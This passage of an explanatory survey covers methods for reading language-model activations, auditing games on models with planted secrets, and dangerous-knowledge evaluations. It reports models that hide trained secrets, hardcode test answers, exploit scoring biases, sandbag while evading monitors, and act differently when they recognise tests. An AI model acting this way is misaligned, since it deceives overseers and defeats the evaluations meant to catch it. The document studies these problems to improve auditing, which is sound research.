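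For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the researchers copied the activation at "Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model. Given the activation from either of the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". Given the one from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates and marriage to Prince Charles.

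Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the paste can add information, so the layer-6 activation may only identify Diana, while later layers supply her dates. The same applies to their test on facts, in which they pasted a subject's activation into prompts such as "The largest city in x". This method clearly beat a trained linear probe on six of 12 kinds of question and clearly lost on one. For the chief executives of companies, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the probes had few training examples, and a Patchscope counted as correct if pasting into any one layer produced the answer.

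When the same model produces the activations and describes them, anything its later layers add is still that model's knowledge. But the researchers also pasted activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, and the descriptions came closer to Wikipedia's. The larger model may be better at describing the activations, or it may know more about the subjects.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder:

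new *h* = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different layers end up with a similar strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Using only the activations, it had to describe the instructions an assistant was following, classify a passage, or produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after. The researchers then tested it on quite different tasks, including games with models that conceal information.

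Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give wrong answers and, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, tend to answer anyway. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the activation lacks it. Someone also has to think of the questions, so the method is still subject to availability bias.

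### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains activations without needing questions about them. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built at Anthropic from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone.

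The researchers scale activations to length 1 and measure how much of their variance the reconstructions explain:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1, and this activation is typical, the autoencoder explains 60% of the variance.

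A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, because it hasn't been trained on inputs where an activation replaces an embedding. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each point. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. At this stage, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

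Reinforcement learning then improved the pair. At each step, the verbalizer described a batch of activations and got a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty limited how far it drifted from its starting behaviour. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions. The procedure did not directly reward true descriptions. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

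Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs for three Claude models five tests on information they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

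### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious cue, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An oracle could have mentioned Russian only if someone had thought to ask it about the user's native language.

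In another case, a calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 26% for problems from a coding benchmark, 16% for a test of destructive actions and under 1% for real conversations. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the low rate for real conversations suggests that false alarms were rarer than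 that.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction representing being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic usually lowered the measure and never raised it. The measure also missed cases in a blackmail test, where the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions suggested.

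### An automated audit

The team then gave NLAs to an AI agent that independently investigated a misbehaving model. This model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the chocolate-adding model in the Jacobian lens tests, had learned to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew these were biases. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

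The NLA helped agents explain odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number they found. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had extended an earlier scoring guide to credit evidence from the model's internals, which probably favoured the NLA.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, the misbehaving model, so its own weights contained information about the biases. Any mention of the biases could have come from the activation or from those weights. This mattered little in this audit, because the information came from the target either way, but it matters more when the verbalizer and target contain different information.

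### Whose knowledge is it?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers report anything beyond the input text and their own knowledge. It uses Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained to answer questions, a forerunner of activation oracles.

Researchers first repeated a common test of verbalizers, which asks for facts such as a country's currency. The verbalizer gets activations from a prompt that names the country. For comparison, the researchers gave the prompt as text to an ordinary copy of the same model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the trained verbalizer both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A verbalizer could therefore score well on this test without reading the target's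 knowledge.

The researchers also trained a model to recover the prompt from the activations. An ordinary Llama then answered from the recovered prompts and again averaged 64%. A verbalizer could do the same implicitly, by working out the prompt's content and answering from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In the first version, each person's details fitted their name, so a reader could guess some of them from it. The second version shuffled the details, and the third used invented ones. The table shows how often each method named the right country.

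| | Details fit the name | Details shuffled | Details invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| **Patchscopes** | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| **Trained verbalizer** | 72% | 3% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer's 72% looks less impressive beside the other two columns. Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer on the invented people and using an ordinary Llama as the target. An accurate translation would have scored zero, but the trained verbalizer gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some may be lucky guesses, but the target had no training on the invented foods and countries, so the answers must have come from the verbalizer.

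The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the failures with the invented people. In a related test, linear probes trained on the target's activations were right only 18–38% of the time, so the activations may have carried little of this information in a usable form.

Karvonen and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work by running the shuffled test on their own oracles. They trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to a copy that had learned about the invented people. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is evidence that oracles can read some knowledge they don't share, but they missed most of it. The open models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

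In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text. The activations apparently held information that the model could not report, though the verbalizer may also have become better at such guesses during training. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model may get more from the text than an auditor gets from the activations.

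### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain plainly false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder named a source that the text didn't mention. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about details.

The public autoencoders for smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. For example, where one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Still, a reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation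 from ten options at least 96% of the time.

These percentages are not quite false-positive rates for knowledge, because the check would count a claim as unsupported even if the verbalizer had correctly reported a fact that the model knew but the text didn't mention. An auditor would most want to see such claims but couldn't use the text to check them.

### Why good reconstruction does not establish truth

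Another team found that an autoencoder whose starting data was false could reconstruct activations almost as well as one that started from Claude's usual guesses. The team trained both on Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude write the starting data, telling it to make every statement false for the second autoencoder. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second's statements were implausible. The first autoencoder's share of plausible statements also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained less of the variance, 61%, but produced far more plausible claims.

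For example, suppose texts about dogs give the activation (1, 0) and recipes give (0, 1), and the verbalizer writes "a recipe" for every dog text and "dogs" for every recipe. If the reconstructor learns to map "a recipe" to (1, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1), reconstruction is perfect even though every description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point, that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

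Real autoencoders probably mix true and false information. Even the descriptions that Claude had to make false almost always quoted the text's last words correctly, which helps reconstruction a lot. The false statements can also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor learns to use. For example, "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are still clues to "Grizzell".

Training longer doesn't reliably reduce errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased in three open models as reconstruction improved.

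### The developers' checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise against trusting single claims. They look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims are more often true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true.

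Paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. These tests would not detect the swap between dogs and recipes, because the translation "une recette" still means "a recipe".

Editing a description is a better test of whether its words have their ordinary meaning. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, which made it give odd numbers more often. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse", changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time. These results are evidence that the edited words have their ordinary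 meaning, but they don't test the rest of the description.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues reconstruct the source text from the activation and answer questions from the reconstruction, which people can inspect. Both approaches measure accuracy against the source text, so neither can confirm a claim about knowledge that the text doesn't contain.

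### What a sound control needs

To show that a verbalizer reads a model's knowledge, researchers need a target model that contains information the verbalizer lacks and that can't be inferred from the input. They also need evidence that the activation carries this information, because otherwise a failure is hard to interpret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies one verbalizer to three copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. All three copies received the same text, yet the descriptions named the word that the given copy was trained to conceal at 12–25% of positions. Text inversion can't explain this, because it would have produced the same answer for every copy.

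Testing for false positives requires the opposite control, a target model that lacks something the verbalizer knows. This is especially important after unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. If an auditor trains an oracle on the original model and applies it to the altered copy, the oracle's weights may still contain the knowledge the copy has lost. The oracle could then describe a dangerous procedure in detail even if the activations encode little more than the procedure's name.

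## Comparing the methods on models with planted secrets

Researchers can compare prompting with internal methods by planting a secret in a model, training it not to state the secret, and seeing which methods find it. Because they know the secret, they can count hits and misses. To count false alarms, they also have to run the methods on models that have no secret.

### A word, an instruction and a gender

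*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Demanding the word directly rarely worked. Reading the models' internals sometimes revealed it, but another language model could also sometimes guess it from the hints.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods on three kinds of secret:

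- **A hidden word:** The word is "gold", "moon" or "flag". It never appears in the training text, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.
- **An encoded instruction:** Each prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model obeys the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, but doesn't reveal it.
- **The user's gender:** The model gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

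The auditor was a small language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, then showed it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method. The auditor had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. Some exchanges contained ordinary requests, and others contained direct demands for the secret. The table gives the auditor's success rate, except for the encoded instruction, where it gives the similarity score of the auditor's best guess, out of 100.

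| | Ordinary request: exchange only | Ordinary request: best internal method | Direct demand: exchange only | Direct demand: best internal method | Direct demand: best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden word** | 42 | 85 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Encoded instruction** | 24 | 49 | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| **User's gender** | 52 | 85 | 50 | 87 | 98 |

Prompting worked better wherever the two approaches were compared. The best methods changed the format of the conversation so that the model was no longer simply answering as an assistant. Cleverly worded demands did little, and no method was good at recovering the hidden word.

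No internal method was best for every secret. Descriptions of SAE features revealed the user's gender more often than the logit lens (87% against 66% on direct demands). Listing the tokens whose embeddings were closest to the activation worked best for the encoded instruction. On ordinary requests, the logit lens lowered the score for the instruction from 24 to 19. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect would not have known which of these outputs to trust.

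How well internal methods work also depends on what the model is doing. The model has to use the secret word to give hints about it, so the lens can find the word. But the model can refuse a demand for the word without retrieving it, so the activations may not contain it.

As a control, the researchers took the internal readings from the original model, which had no secret. These readings didn't help the auditor find the gender, and they reduced its success with the hidden word from 42% to between 9% and 30%. The useful readings therefore came from the planted secret.

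### Hidden goals and habits

In an auditing game, investigators receive a model and have to discover what its makers trained into it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 on a model with the same hidden goal as the chocolate-adding model in the Jacobian lens tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. The teams' tools included SAEs.

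People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can repeat it as often as the researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to stick with its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess to it. The benchmark therefore measures how well tools uncover hidden habits, not how well they list the facts a model knows. The investigator is an agent that can chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

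With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the three best tools, it succeeded 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of the time. All three were prompting methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. The same methods did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, partly because it often didn't use them.

Among the internal tools, activation oracles and one way of steering the model's activations did best. The logit lens and SAEs helped little. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

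The result also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models to keep it secret. They trained some models on documents about the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, and they used a weaker and a stronger form of secrecy training. For document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

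The agent can miss a secret even when a method gives it useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, SAE features about AI regulation helped the agent find a hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting methods.

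In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into several hundred models, then trained one small set of extra weights that made each model describe its own. Adding these weights to the AuditBench models raised the agent's success rate to 59%. The researchers report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best, so the lead may be very small.

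A model described a behaviour in 22–26% of its replies if it acquired the behaviour after the researchers had trained the extra weights, but in only 8–10% if the behaviour was already in the model they started from. This is their most relevant result for knowledge from ordinary training, because what a model learned in pretraining is also there from the start.

### When the model can't explain itself

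Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether internal methods reveal anything that a good question would not. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed attributes. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

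When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best, with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 73.0% from the ten decisions alone and 79.4% from the best internal method. When they had learned no explanation, the ten decisions gave 75.0%, and the best internal method, which estimates how much each attribute contributed to the decision, gave 79.7%. The logit lens, SAEs and a method for tracing a model's internal circuits gave no reliable improvement.

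Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens's output mostly reflected which attribute it was reading, not whether that attribute affected the decision. Here again, information can be decodable from a model without the model using it, so a correct reading may not help predict what the model does.

The logit lens may have been at a disadvantage, though. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 of these models and found that their training had made them worse at conversation. Retraining them with a gentler method restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

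### Why planted secrets can be easy to find

Training on a single narrow subject can change a model even when it is processing text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this by running unrelated web text through a model before and after such training:

δ = average of (*h*(after) − *h*(before))

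Here *h* is the residual stream halfway through the model, and the average covers 10,000 passages. The researchers calculated δ separately for each of the first five tokens, then translated it into words with the logit lens and a Patchscope. They also added δ to the model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary", and with δ added, the model answered unrelated requests with recipes.

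The team tested 33 models with planted facts, habits or secret words. An agent that had this information and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that lacked the information but could send 50 prompts identified it for 39%. Both did worse on details, with the first agent scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

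Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context. When the researchers cancelled the shift, the models they examined got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

A fact learned in pretraining is unlikely to leave such a trace. The documents that mention it are a tiny part of a huge and varied collection, so a bias towards it in all text would not improve the model's predictions. Auditors also have no earlier copy of the model that lacks only that fact, so they have nothing to subtract. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

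Cywiński's team had this problem in an early draft of their study, where internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data for the word and gender models, and the results above come from those later versions.

Adding unrelated text to the training data may not be enough to hide a planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. But when Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts, the accuracy of activation oracles fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four. Training a second model on the first one's replies hid the behaviour more reliably. Oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained on replies,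 although both groups showed it about equally often.

Planting can also make a secret harder to read. *How to train your model organism* found that, across 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens showed more of the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on planted secrets can therefore favour one method over another.

### Topics that developers have suppressed

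Some models have secrets that no researcher planted. Several Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these subjects, the models refuse, change the subject or say something false, but they sometimes answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used these models to test methods on knowledge acquired through ordinary training.

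The researchers wrote 90 questions and compiled over 1,500 facts that belong in the answers. The facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and another model checked them. In ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them. It may still have been withholding the other 27%, or it may never have learned them.

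Two prompting methods that improved honesty in this model and in Qwen3-32B also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write the user's side of the conversation made the answers less honest than asking normally, even though it had been the best method for all three planted secrets.

Internal methods had mixed results. SAE features mostly reflected the words in the text and rarely added information. Casademunt and colleagues also trained a probe on unrelated statements and used it to detect false answers. The probe did about as well as asking the model to judge its own answer when tested on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one.

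The test was probably easier than an audit because the researchers knew which facts to look for and chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Hidden facts would be harder to find if the model never stated them or if the auditors didn't already know them.

### From a game to an audit

In most of these games, there is always a secret to find. The investigator in AuditBench also makes ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty. False alarms matter far more in a real audit, because the auditor doesn't know whether the model has a secret.

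The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which false alarms counted as errors, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. The investigating team classified only one model correctly, missing one of the concealing models and flagging all three harmless ones. Probes did better than studying the models' answers, but the odd habits triggered false alarms in the probes too.

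*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

A low rate of false alarms is not enough if most of the candidates are things the model doesn't know. Take an invented example in which an auditor has a list of 10,000 dangerous facts, and the model knows 50 of them. The method finds 60% of the known facts and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

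true hits = 0.60 × 50 = 30

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

precision = 30 / (30 + 199) = 13%

About seven of every eight facts flagged in the audit are false alarms. In a game with 100 candidates, 50 of them known, the same method would produce 30 true hits and one false alarm, for a precision of 97%. Precision is lower in the audit because known items are a hundred times rarer there, even though the method is equally good in both cases.

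A second check can help a great deal. Suppose the auditor tests the 229 flagged facts with another method that has the same error rates, and keeps only those that both methods flag. The result depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes:

| | True hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First method alone** | 30 | 199 | 13% |
| **Second method makes independent errors** | 18 | 4 | 82% |
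| **Second method repeats half of the false alarms** | 18 | 100 | 15% |

Two readings of the same activations are weaker confirmation than they appear, because they are hard to make independent. If the prompt names a chemical, a lens and an SAE may both show it simply because the name is in the text. A better second check might be to ask the model for a detail that appears in neither the prompt nor the list.

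Requiring both methods to agree also raises the number of missed facts from 20 to 32. Before the test, any fact on the list had a 1 in 200 chance of being known. Among the 9,771 facts that the first method didn't flag, 20 are known, or about 1 in 490.

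## Auditing a model for dangerous knowledge

An audit for dangerous knowledge can ask three different questions:

- **Does the model hold the knowledge?** The answer depends only on the weights, and enumeration tries to find it.
- **Will the model give the knowledge to a user?** The answer also depends on training to refuse and on any filters that the developer runs alongside the model.
- **Does the model make a person more able to cause harm?** The answer depends on the person and their resources as well. Researchers call the difference that a model makes *uplift*.

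A model can contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A developer can also change what users get without changing what the model has learned. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) in fields such as virology.

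### Why a list of facts does not measure uplift

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can stop the project. Suppose there are 20 steps and someone gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. A list could show that a model knows a relevant fact about every step, but not how much its help would raise those percentages. That depends on whether the model can combine the steps and diagnose failures, and on whether the person has or can acquire the necessary practical skills.

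Two people with access to the same stored facts can also get very different amounts of help from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests before release, describes reviewers finding quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

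### How developers test now

Anthropic sets two thresholds for how much a model could help people with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

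Refusals would make a model look less capable than it is, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Even this version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. On one set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Small differences between models on this test mean little, since an update to it reversed the order of two earlier models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% and Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version, but on the new one Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic plans to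 drop another test, on designing DNA, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a harmful plan with the model and then rate its help. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, one person's rating can change the overall result. No reviewer gave the model a 4, although it had scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology questions.

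A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on an earlier model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and other groups also had Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial by the six other developers it examined.

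In April 2026, Anthropic reported a virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for those with only the internet. This is clear uplift, although a protocol with four critical failures would presumably not work. Such trials come closest to measuring what matters, but they test plans on paper, and small groups can reliably detect only large differences.

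In another exercise for Mythos 5.1, teams worked on a beneficial task, planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of the five teams paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no team without it for comparison.

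In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from similar exercises with the next version. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

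Government institutes test some models too. An earlier system card from Anthropic lists biological red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and separate testing by the UK AI Security Institute. But Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself.

When developers can't rule out a dangerous capability, they may assume the model has it. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds the question hard to settle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does the same. This approach avoids having to prove that knowledge is absent, but it works only while the developer controls access, because anyone can remove the safeguards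 once the weights are public.

CB-2 is harder to handle in this way, because Anthropic has concluded that its models don't reach it. In June 2026, Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### When a model holds back

All of these tests rely on outputs, so they can fail if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a summary by MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an experiment in which researchers told the model to give worse answers than it could and to hide that it was doing so, and monitoring systems rarely caught it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would sandbag without being told to.

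To look for sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model score 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the helpful-only version's automated CB-1 tests. None scored above 1 out of 10. By the 3/*n* bound, this would limit the rate of recognisable sandbagging to about 0.6%, but a wrong answer from a model that is holding back may look just like an honest mistake. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which may make it harder to monitor.

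A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A model that expects a penalty for showing dangerous knowledge might hide it, so the knowledge would look absent. One that regards the situation as fake might instead give harmful help that it would refuse in real use. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

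Internal methods can help investigators spot when a model may be treating a prompt as a test. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, using a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in sentences. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the model complied even though the descriptions suggested that it represented the situation as a test of whether it would refuse. In a long simulated conversation about emotional support, the descriptions mentioned scoring and evaluation, although the prompts did not. Some of these descriptions might not reflect the activations, but they give investigators a reason to repeat a test in a more realistic form.

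Anthropic's table of chemical and biological tests includes no lens, dictionary or verbalizer. At present, internal methods mainly help developers judge whether they can trust a model's behaviour in tests, rather than helping them list what it knows about weapons.

### A benchmark for hazardous knowledge

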